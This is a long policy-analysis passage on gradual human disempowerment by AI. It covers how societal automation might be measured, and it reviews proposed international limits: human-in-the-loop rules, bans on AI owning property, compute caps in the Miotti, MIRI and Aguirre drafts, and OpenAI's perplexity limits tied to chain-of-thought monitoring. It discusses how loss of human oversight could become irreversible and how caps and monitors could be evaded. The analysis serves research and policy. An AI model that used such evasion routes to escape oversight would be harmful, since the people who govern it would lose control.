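Another objection is that everyone could have an AI system that understood their interests and argued for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, but Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they would not be enough, because companies and governments would have representatives too and could pay for much more computing power.

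Big companies already hire better lawyers than their customers can, but both sides still rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit a corporation. Kulveit expects this to stop once individuals rely on cheap AI models and companies on expensive ones. A company's AI systems could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal AI representatives with different aims would struggle to agree.

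Kulveit admits that the outcome of such contests is uncertain. His research group began experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but had to cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money. One reader suggested a partial solution in which the government gives each citizen an equally powerful representative, and the representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. Wealth would give no advantage inside the parliament, but the government would have to maintain it and obey its decisions. Kulveit likewise concludes that people would need a state committed to protecting their power.

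People might also come to want different things. Davidson argues that consumers will limit what AI can do to culture, because they decide what to watch and read. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want, and that people with hardly any money can influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with chatbots, describes how teams of people and AI might produce work that departs from what the people would value if they worked alone. If these teams were also more efficient, they would still outcompete others, and more and more important work would move away from human values.

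### Replacing wages with payments

If people lose their wages, a government could tax the automated companies and pay everyone an income. This may be hard to fund, because many countries tax labour more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the effect on the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12% but moves income from workers to owners, who pay less tax on it. Automating more of the public sector saves money on services, but if their provision responds to demand, the lost tax revenue exceeds the saving in 25 of the 27 member states. If foreign investors own the new machines, even more of the income goes untaxed.

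The model probably understates the problem, since it leaves out any fall in employment. But it also takes tax rates as given, and a determined government might solve the shortage of money by raising taxes on capital.

Kulveit and colleagues' main reply would still apply, because redistribution would make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. Workers who dislike one employer can look for another, and they can strike together. People who live on a government payment have only one source of income and no labor to withhold if the government cuts it.

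To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income of their own that parliament wouldn't have to approve each year. They would still need courts to protect their investments, but the government would have to take the investments back openly, whereas it can reduce the real value of a benefit simply by not raising it with prices.

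### Past machines and organised resistance

Earlier waves of automation did not take power away from people in general. In the countries that industrialised first, most workers eventually won higher wages and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those machines replaced people in some tasks but made them more valuable in others, so employers and governments still needed them. AI could be different if it also did the new jobs that automation created. This answer depends on a prediction about AI that history alone cannot confirm or refute.

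The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* predicts the opposite. It argues that the large economic effects will take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and that people will spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. The low share of employees who use AI every day is consistent with the first prediction. The second is harder to accept for work that consists of many quick decisions. The official who has 96 seconds for each file is already employed to control software, but has too little time to exercise much control.

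Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the loss of influence, and treat people as onlookers when those who lose their jobs or their independence in fact organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The professionals whom AI threatens today may be better placed to resist, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop so differently that a single worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

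This is a serious gap in the argument, but the historical cases are not very reassuring. As Jedlička acknowledges, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government used soldiers to suppress it. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolution and suppose that automated security forces would keep it from succeeding. If they are right, resistance is most likely to work early, while governments still depend on people who might sympathise with the protesters.

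### A threshold that nobody has found

A steady decline in people's influence becomes a permanent loss only if, at some point, they have too little left to win back the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three things that have to be shown to establish such a loss: that people have handed over important decisions, that they have lost meaningful influence as a result, and that they have no realistic way to recover it. Evidence for one does not establish the next. For example, a country may delegate a great deal and still be able to replace its software, change its laws and take decisions back.

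Even if losses of influence in one system cause losses in the others, people lose all their influence only if that effect is strong enough. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the economy, culture and the state, and automation directly removes 10 points from each. Suppose too that for every point the other two systems lose on average, each system loses a further half a point. If *x* is the total loss in each system, then *x* = 10 + 0.5*x*, and the decline stops at 20 points. If the further loss is 0.9 points instead, then *x* = 10 + 0.9*x*, and people lose all 100. Jedlička's resistance reduces the loss. If people win back 0.4 points for every point they lose, the second case becomes *x* = 10 + 0.9*x* − 0.4*x*, and the loss is 20 points again.

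Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the argument shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is. 80,000 Hours thinks more people should work on the problem, but is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are. *Policy myopia* argues that the loss of human influence becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest decisions.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) comes closest to a worked-out threshold, although it deals with human skills, not political power. In its model, people's abilities can settle at a high or a low level, and they fall to the low one once AI is good enough. Removing the AI does not restore them quickly, because people relearn far more slowly than they forget. The paper compares this to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes. According to the paper, current evidence supports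 the rates at which skills decay, but not the threshold itself. Long-term studies could test for the threshold by checking whether skills drop suddenly as AI improves and whether they recover more slowly than they declined.

People disagree about what to do while the threshold is unknown. Davidson would mostly leave the problem for later, since a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Davidson's advice is sensible only if the warning signs come before the point of no return, and dangerous otherwise.

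Some limit could be justified even if people could later regain their influence. If recovery took 50 years of conflict, preventing the loss might still be worth large sacrifices. But a law that sets a specific limit needs a reason for choosing 60% rather than 40% or 80%, and the argument doesn't yet provide one.

### Limits as a stopgap

Kulveit and colleagues recommend some limits. Governments could require human oversight and tax AI revenues progressively, and societies could develop norms that support human agency. The researchers also want better ways to measure how much influence people still have. But they expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because limits reduce the value AI can create, give people a reason to evade them, and require international coordination.

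At least two of these difficulties get worse as AI improves. Banning a machine that does a job for 5% less than a person costs the public little, and few companies will risk a fine to evade the ban. If the machine does the job for a hundredth of the price, the ban costs the public far more and companies have a much stronger incentive to cheat. The pressure to abandon or evade a permanent cap would therefore be greatest when people most needed it.

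Davidson would object even to a temporary limit once there was strong evidence that AI systems were deeply aligned with human interests. Davidson thinks that letting people decide at that point could be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This objection depends on people still being able to change their minds later, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Kulveit and colleagues look for a lasting solution in research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems directed towards human values. No one has yet worked out how to do this. A limit could allow time for that research and for practical changes, such as taxing capital more heavily or giving every citizen a share in automated companies. Their reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for a pace limit, with a list of things to finish before it ends, than for a permanent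 ceiling.

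## How the automation of a whole society could be measured

Before a law can cap automation at 60% or 80%, lawmakers have to decide what the figure is a percentage of. Kulveit and colleagues suggest continuing to track labour's share of national income and also tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They propose these measures as warning signs that humans are losing influence, not as legal limits, which would need to be much more precise.

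### Five candidates

The most obvious measure is the share of tasks that machines do. It closely follows the definition of automation and would show machines gradually replacing people in ordinary work. But someone has to list the tasks and decide how much weight each one gets. Running a reception desk could be listed as one task or twenty, and a simple count gives filing a letter the same weight as removing an appendix.

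Labour's share of national income is the part of a country's income paid to workers. Statistical agencies already publish it, and it would fall towards zero if machines replaced nearly everyone. However, it also falls for other reasons. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad among the causes of its long decline in the United States. The share can even stay level while machines take over work, if the remaining employees get large enough raises.

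Measuring AI's share of output would distinguish AI from other capital, such as lorries and office buildings. But people and AI often produce things together, which makes AI's share hard to isolate. If a lawyer pays €2 for an AI system to draft a contract and sells the contract for €1,000, the AI's cost is 0.2% of the price, though it may have done most of the drafting. A measure based on AI's cost would understate the work it does by more as AI becomes cheaper.

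The share of major decisions made mainly by AI comes closest to measuring decision authority, but it requires definitions of "major" and "mainly". "Mainly" is harder to define, because a manager who follows the software's advice 99 times in 100 may have checked it carefully every time or never.

Unsupervised spending is easier to count, because payments leave records. But a prison sentence or a refusal of housing benefit involves no purchase, so this measure leaves out many of the decisions that people most want to keep in human hands.

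### One firm, several answers

These measures can give very different results even for a single firm. A company with 100 employees might make 1,000 purchasing decisions a month, handing the 900 smallest to an AI system and leaving the 100 largest to its managers. The small purchases average €1,000 and the large ones €81,000, so the company spends €9 million a month on purchases. The 20 clerks who used to make the small purchases each earned €3,000 a month, out of a total monthly wage bill of €400,000.

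| Measure | Calculation | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Value of decisions | €0.9 million of €9 million | 10% |
| Wages, if the clerks lose their jobs | €60,000 of €400,000 | 15% |
| Wages, if the clerks move to other work at the same pay | €0 of €400,000 | 0% |
| Major decisions, meaning the 100 largest | 0 of 100 | 0% |

Under a 50% cap, the company breaks the law only if the law measures automation by counting decisions. The figure for wages depends on what happens to the clerks afterwards, even though the AI does the same work either way.

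If the AI instead makes the 100 largest purchases and the clerks make the rest, the company is 10% automated by number of purchases and 90% by value. If the managers stay on the payroll, it is 0% automated by wages. Most people would say this company has given up more control than the original one, yet it looks barely automated when measured by number of decisions.

Weighting decisions by their monetary value works better here, but it would work badly in a hospital, where choosing which patient to treat first may have no price. Even in this company, a €1,000 order may matter little to the buyer but decide whether a small supplier survives.

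### Surveys and usage records

Most current figures measure whether people and firms use AI at all. Just over 21% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot a question or AI runs the whole warehouse.

The US think tank EIG (2026) points out that the share of tasks done with AI varies widely among users, and that some workers do not know they are using AI because it is built into specialised software. A survey can therefore overstate automation by counting light users and understate it by missing AI that workers do not recognise.

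AI companies can see more of how people use their models. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations in its Economic Index into automation and augmentation. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document", or only sends the result back for changes. In the 2025 edition, 77% of business uses through Anthropic's programming interface were automated, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat site. By the March 2026 edition, augmentation had risen slightly in both.

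Automation can grow even as the automated share of conversations falls. If conversations double from 100 to 200 while the automated share falls from 50% to 48%, automated conversations still rise from 50 to 96. Anthropic's records also leave out work that people do without AI or with a competitor's model, so they cannot be used to calculate the automated share for a whole economy.

Different ways of estimating the share of a job that AI can do also disagree. In Anthropic's June edition, about 9,700 users estimated how much of their work AI could do. Their estimates were higher than Claude's usage records suggested, but lower than a common estimate of what a language model could do in theory. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These users are far from typical, since about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

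Brookings proposes an index that would combine surveys with AI companies' usage data to track adoption by sector and region. The index would fill some of these gaps, but it would not show who makes the decisions.

### Tests of paid work

Other researchers test what AI could take over. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. When the test appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

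A score of 15.8% does not mean that AI could do 15.8% of all work, because the test excludes physical labour and anything that requires direct contact with a client, such as tutoring (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace a whole profession, because the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and relatively self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

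The index also shows how hard it would be to automate the measuring. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while humans accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which may be good enough for tracking progress, but a cap depends on the actual level of automation.

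Partly successful work also complicates measurement. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The measured level of automation would therefore be 65% if based on requirements met, but zero if based on finished tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, again found that none met the standard for employees.

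Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still cannot do, but it would be a serious error in a measure of total automation, which would then leave out the work that machines had taken over.

### Labour's share and AI's output

National accounts have the advantage of covering the whole economy. Labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the November 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs*. Kulveit and colleagues cite a different series, in which labour's share of US GDP stayed at around 60% for more than a century. A legal limit based on labour's share would have to specify which series it used.

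A cap based on labour's share would also have to deal with revisions to the data. In September, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share for the second quarter at 52.8%. By November the agency was calling 53.0% the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0%. If a law had required labour's share to stay at 53% or more, the September figure would have shown a breach that the revised figure did not.

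AI's share of output is harder to find because the US accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* notes. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) therefore uses the electricity consumption of US data centres to work out how many hours AI chips ran, then multiplies those hours by the price of renting such chips. By this method, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

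AI can also be measured as a separate economy that trades with the human one. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE 2026) estimates that this "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the size of the US economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year.

The growth rate depends heavily on how the calculation treats quality. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, but quality-adjusted AI production rose more than 20-fold. A cap of tenfold growth in AI production a year would have had no effect if it counted dollars, but would have blocked more than half of that year's output if it adjusted for quality. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better test scores may not bring equal economic value. They also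 had to assume that AI companies use half their computing power to develop models and half to run them.

Better official figures may come soon. In June 2026, Vipin Arora, director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). One established method is a "satellite account", which gathers activity scattered across many industries. Such accounts already exist for tourism and the marine economy (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*). But Arora's definition of AI production includes the construction of data centres, so building one would raise the figure before any machine had taken over a decision.

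### Whether a thermostat counts

A thermostat that checks the temperature every minute decides 1,440 times a day whether to run the heating. If each of these decisions counts, machines already make most of the decisions in many homes. Spreadsheets also do sums that rooms full of clerks once did by hand, so a cap on automation in this broad sense would come far too late.

Lawmakers could choose a base year and count only the work that machines have taken over since then. A 2026 base would exclude existing thermostats and spreadsheets, but it would also exclude tasks that nobody did in 2026. Suppose people keep making all of their 1,000 decisions while AI systems start making 9,000 new ones. Machines have then taken over 0% of the old decisions but make 90% of the current ones. The 0% figure is more useful if the concern is that people will lose practice, and the 90% figure is more useful if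 the concern is that events will depend less on what people decide.

Another option is to count only AI. This would exclude most thermostats, but also simple programs that can refuse someone housing benefit. Firms could then lower their figures by replacing an AI model with a long list of fixed rules, without returning any authority to people.

A third way is to count only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, a test taken from Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. This excludes a thermostat's adjustments but includes the refusal of a benefit claim, whatever kind of software made the decision. It is the best of these baselines for measuring decision authority. It would still miss most of the decisions in Critch and Russell's "production web", in which automated companies buy steel and freight from one another, so a measure of the whole society would have to add large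 commercial decisions.

### How firms would respond

A statistic often becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. The purchasing company, where the AI makes 90% of decisions by number, could easily get below a cap of 50% without returning any purchases to people. It could ask its staff to make 801 more decisions a month about trivial things, such as the colour of envelopes, so that the AI made 900 of 1,801. Or it could describe the AI's 900 purchases as one monthly plan, so that the AI made one of 101 decisions.

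Other measures invite other tricks:

- If the law set a minimum for labour's share, the company could pay its directors larger bonuses, which also count as pay.
- If it limited unsupervised spending, a clerk could sign each day's orders without reading them.
- If it limited the value of automated decisions, the company could sign one large contract with an automated wholesaler and let the wholesaler choose the goods. A foreign wholesaler would take those decisions out of the national figures altogether.

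It makes sense to start measuring automation before a cap takes effect. While the figures serve only as a warning, firms gain little by distorting them, so data from those years may be the most reliable. Under a cap, firms would have more reason to distort the figures as AI improved and the cap cost them more.

### Work and authority

Even an accurate measure of labour can fail to show who decides. If caseworkers at a welfare agency do nearly all the tasks but a software score determines who gets the money, labour's share of the work stays high even though the staff have no authority. Conversely, a country might let machines do 95% of its work while elected councils still set the rules, understand the results and can change course.

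Anthropic's June figures show the same difference within single conversations. Anthropic sorts conversations into automation and augmentation, and also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Requests to translate a document count as automation but have some of the lowest autonomy ratings, because the original text largely determines the answer. A long discussion of a business plan may count as augmentation even if the user accepts every suggestion, as many people did with the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

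How often people give the AI input also depends on the product. On Claude's chat and office products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, where the model works through longer jobs by itself, the median session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt. Measuring the share of blog posts written with AI would not show this difference.

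A measure of authority would also have to include people's ability to take decisions back, which the share of work done by machines doesn't measure. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with society's capacity to control it, but point out that neither has an agreed measure, so nobody can yet calculate the gap between them.

### From one firm to a country

A more detailed approach is to score each role inside an organisation. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. The researchers developed it at the Spanish bank Santander's AI research lab and tried it on simplified profiles of typical roles. It is a research proposal, not the bank's policy.

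The protocol leaves a role with a person unless automating it would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores four risks from 0 to 1: losing knowledge that nobody has written down, becoming less able to cope when systems fail, breaking future rules on human oversight, and losing public trust. If either of the first two risks scores 0.70 or higher, a person keeps the role. If the regulatory risk scores that high, AI does the work under human supervision, and if the risk to trust does, AI assists while a person decides. For example, an adviser in a bank branch scores about 0.90 on the risk to trust, so the adviser continues to decide.

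Roles that pass every test face a final check for several moderate risks at once. It combines the scores for knowledge (*K*), resilience (*R*), regulation (*G*) and trust (*T*):

*total risk* = 0.30*K* + 0.25*R* + 0.30*G* + 0.15*T*

The total must be below 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 on all four measures passes each separate test, but its total is also 0.65, so a person has to supervise the AI.

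The protocol also measures how much of a whole process a firm has automated by dividing the minutes for automated steps by the minutes for all steps. At 80% or more, it issues a warning about "automation debt", the accumulated risk from many steps that each seemed safe to automate. For example, a bank that automates all five steps of issuing a loan scores 100% and gets the warning. If a regulation requires a person to supervise the lending decision, the bank scores 80% but gets no warning.

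The arithmetic would be easy to extend to a country. If a bank has automated 80,000 of its 100,000 minutes of work and a school has automated 10,000 of its 100,000, together they are 45% automated. But the results would be hard to interpret, for several reasons.

Automated steps have to be measured by the minutes a person would need to do them. Suppose the automated steps in a process would take a person 80 minutes and the human steps take 20, so the process scores 80%. If the machine finishes its part in one minute and the firm enters that time instead, the score falls to about 5%. Faster machines would then make the country look less automated. Even minutes of human work are an uncertain guide to how hard a task is for AI, since AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer.

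A step that AI carries out under human supervision counts as not automated, so firms could lower the national figure by appointing supervisors who never intervene. The warning is even easier to avoid, because one legally required human step cancels it for the whole process. A country could require one signature in every process and receive no warnings, even if nominal approval had replaced human decisions almost everywhere.

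The risk scores would be even harder to add up. Their weights reflect the judgment of experts at one bank's lab, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues expect them to differ between industries. Two hospitals could give the same job different scores without either making a mistake. The scores also concern risks to the organisation. A government that replaced its police with machines might have a very resilient force, while its citizens lost an important protection against a coup.

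The protocol is therefore more useful to a firm that wants to know what it might lose than to a government that wants a national total. To estimate that total, a statistical agency could randomly sample important decisions, meaning those that significantly affect a person and large commercial ones. Inspectors would check whether anyone had the time, knowledge and power to decide each case differently, and could test some reviewers with planted errors. A sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the national share that someone could have decided differently, if the agency had a complete list to draw from and the inspectors judged correctly. This estimate would be harder to fake than a count of signatures. But a firm could not use it to work out whether it may automate its next decision, so a government with a national cap would still have to divide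 the cap among firms.

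## Proposals for an international cap

No government proposal or treaty draft made public by December 2026 appears to set a numerical ceiling on the automation of a whole society. Advocates of an international limit have instead proposed limits on things that are easier to define, such as who may run a company, how much computation may go into a model, or how soon a new model may help build the next one. A few of these limits would keep decisions with people, but most aim to prevent a catastrophe and would affect human decisions only indirectly.

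### A human in every company

Schulman's "leash" would make an AI system ask a person for approval before any consequential action. A year later, in Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he discussed what to do if waiting put companies at a competitive disadvantage. Patel compared a company to a computer program whose slowest step limits the benefit of speeding up the others, a rule known as Amdahl's law. For example, if a product launch takes 100 hours of work and people do ten of them, making the rest ten times faster with AI cuts the total to 19 hours. A rival that lets AI do everything at that speed needs ten.

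Schulman said that if companies with any humans in the loop lost to companies with none, there would have to be a rule against running a whole company without humans. Patel objected that someone would have to define the important processes and monitor every firm in the world, and asked what would happen if China refused. Schulman replied that either every country would have to agree to the rule, or every provider of AI models would have to impose it on its customers.

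The second route is to enforce the cap through model providers, since there are only a few dozen serious ones but millions of companies. A provider could refuse to serve a company that never shows signs of human decisions. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider sees what it does. To prevent this, providers would have to stop releasing such models, and the ones already released would still be available.

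The rule also requires very little, since one person per company is enough. Britain already requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware allows only humans on a corporation's board. A director who signs whatever the software proposes would satisfy both laws, and so would the overwhelmed boards in Critch and Russell's "production web". To protect decision authority, Schulman's rule would have to specify which decisions the human makes and how much time they spend on each.

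Schulman's argument for the rule is mostly about mistakes, so it would weaken as AI improved. He suggested that AI-run companies might do better most of the time but occasionally fail badly, and that making people liable for the damage might already discourage such companies. He thought it might be fine to let AI systems run companies if they were completely benevolent and more accountable to people than people are.

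### Keeping property in human hands

Another proposal would restrict what AI can own rather than what it can run. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI owning assets and participating in markets among possible safeguards against gradual disempowerment. The American states of Idaho and Utah took a step in this direction when they passed laws denying AI legal personhood, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, holding financial accounts or serving as company directors.

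Rules on whether AI systems may own property need no numerical limit, because they either allow ownership or forbid it. Courts, banks and land registries could enforce them with the records they already keep. An international agreement would still help, because countries usually recognise companies registered abroad. If one small state allowed AI systems to own companies, those companies could buy land and shares almost anywhere, much as firms registered in tax havens do now.

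The ban does not prevent AI from controlling property that belongs to someone else. A pension fund could let software choose all its investments while its members remained the owners. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some US company laws would also let a person found a firm, bind it by contract to follow a program's instructions, and then leave it without any human members. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every company to have a human owner.

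A ban on trading by AI would be harder to enforce, because programs already place a large share of the orders on big stock exchanges. Regulators would have to distinguish an AI that trades from a program that carries out a person's order over several hours. The whole approach protects ownership, which matters a great deal if Davidson is right that people could keep their influence as owners, and much less if, as Kulveit believes, formal rights stop giving people real power.

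### Miotti's compute cap

The most detailed international drafts limit computing power. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty whose Article II would require states to prohibit any AI system above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. Article II would also ban AI that matches human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks, regardless of how much computation it needs.

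Article II would require states to prohibit the training of systems above the threshold, as well as their deployment, possession and use for civilian or military purposes. Applied to existing models, this would end the use of GPT-4 and nearly all the stronger models that followed it. Companies that had automated work with those models would have to find another tool or hand the work back to people. No other input cap discussed here would reduce existing automation.

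Under Article III, the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Miotti expects it to fall, because better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation. Article VI would commit states to negotiate an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that people could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Until the agency existed, states would enforce the treaty themselves, report where their large concentrations of chips are, and rehearse stopping a training run before or just after it crossed the threshold.

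The preamble names uncontrolled AI, misuse and an arms race as the dangers. It does not mention keeping decisions with people.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, has published a longer text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article IV uses the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, but applies it only to new training runs, which may not exceed it. Further training of a finished model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand and give the training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

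The agency's staff would propose changes to these numbers, and its executive council would approve them by majority vote. The council would consist of 15 governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but those five would have no veto. In an emergency, the agency's director could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days. The council could also permit larger runs, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology, which include some of the automation that other writers most want.

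Enforcement depends mainly on monitoring chips. Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 73 days to reach the limit of 10²³ for further training. A small company could therefore exceed the limit for further training within months on unmonitored hardware.

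Articles VI and VIII extend the controls to chip factories and to research on more efficient AI. Under Article X, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. If a state broke the treaty, the council could call for sanctions. Article XII authorises other states, as a last resort, to sabotage an offending project, seize its chips or destroy them by force, even in a country that never joined.

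MIRI's draft would still let companies use the models they already have. Article VII requires inspectors to distinguish permitted inference (running a finished model) from prohibited training. Suppose 16 chips could run a model that decides one benefit claim a second. The model would decide 86,400 claims a day, as many as 1,800 officials could at ten minutes each, and the agency that owned the chips would not have to declare them. MIRI would not regard this as a flaw, because the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, not to keep officials in charge of benefits.

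### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closer to addressing automation. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad scope and high intelligence because they would let machines replace people wholesale. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of these three properties or remains under guaranteed human control.

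Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times what Miotti and MIRI would allow. When he wrote, in March 2025, this was more than anyone had used for a model. He would also limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, which by his rough conversion equals about 100,000 H100 chips. The speed limit is meant to keep AI from thinking and acting too fast for people to follow, which also worried Wiener in 1960.

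The governments of the countries where the AI systems run would set and enforce both caps. The United States and China, at least, would first have to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence, and then make an agreement that each could verify. Aguirre does not think this needs a world authority, since only a handful of companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Those companies could build chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless someone renews their licence. Strict legal liability and a licensing system would cover dangerous models that stay within the caps.

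Aguirre acknowledges that the caps are a weak safeguard because computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent general AI that could severely disrupt society. A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, work that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, so the cap would have to fall a hundredfold to keep out equally capable models.

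The speed limit is the only one of these rules that directly restricts how AI operates, but it applies to each system separately. A company that reached the limit with one system could run a second, provided the two were not connected, and any number of companies could do the same.

### Pachocki's capability limits

In an essay on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

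OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

*log-perplexity* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

On OpenAI's main test, where a lower score means better predictions, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. OpenAI saw striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would reach about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

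Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity cap responds to better algorithms as well as to more chips. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity the better guide. But it can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, although nearly three years separated them and the later model could do far more. OpenAI had made its progress in the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would not have stopped any of it.

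The scores also depend on the test. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), and other companies use different data. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he has not named a first limit or a date. Developers might be allowed to go further after reaching certain milestones, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who would verify that this milestone had been met.

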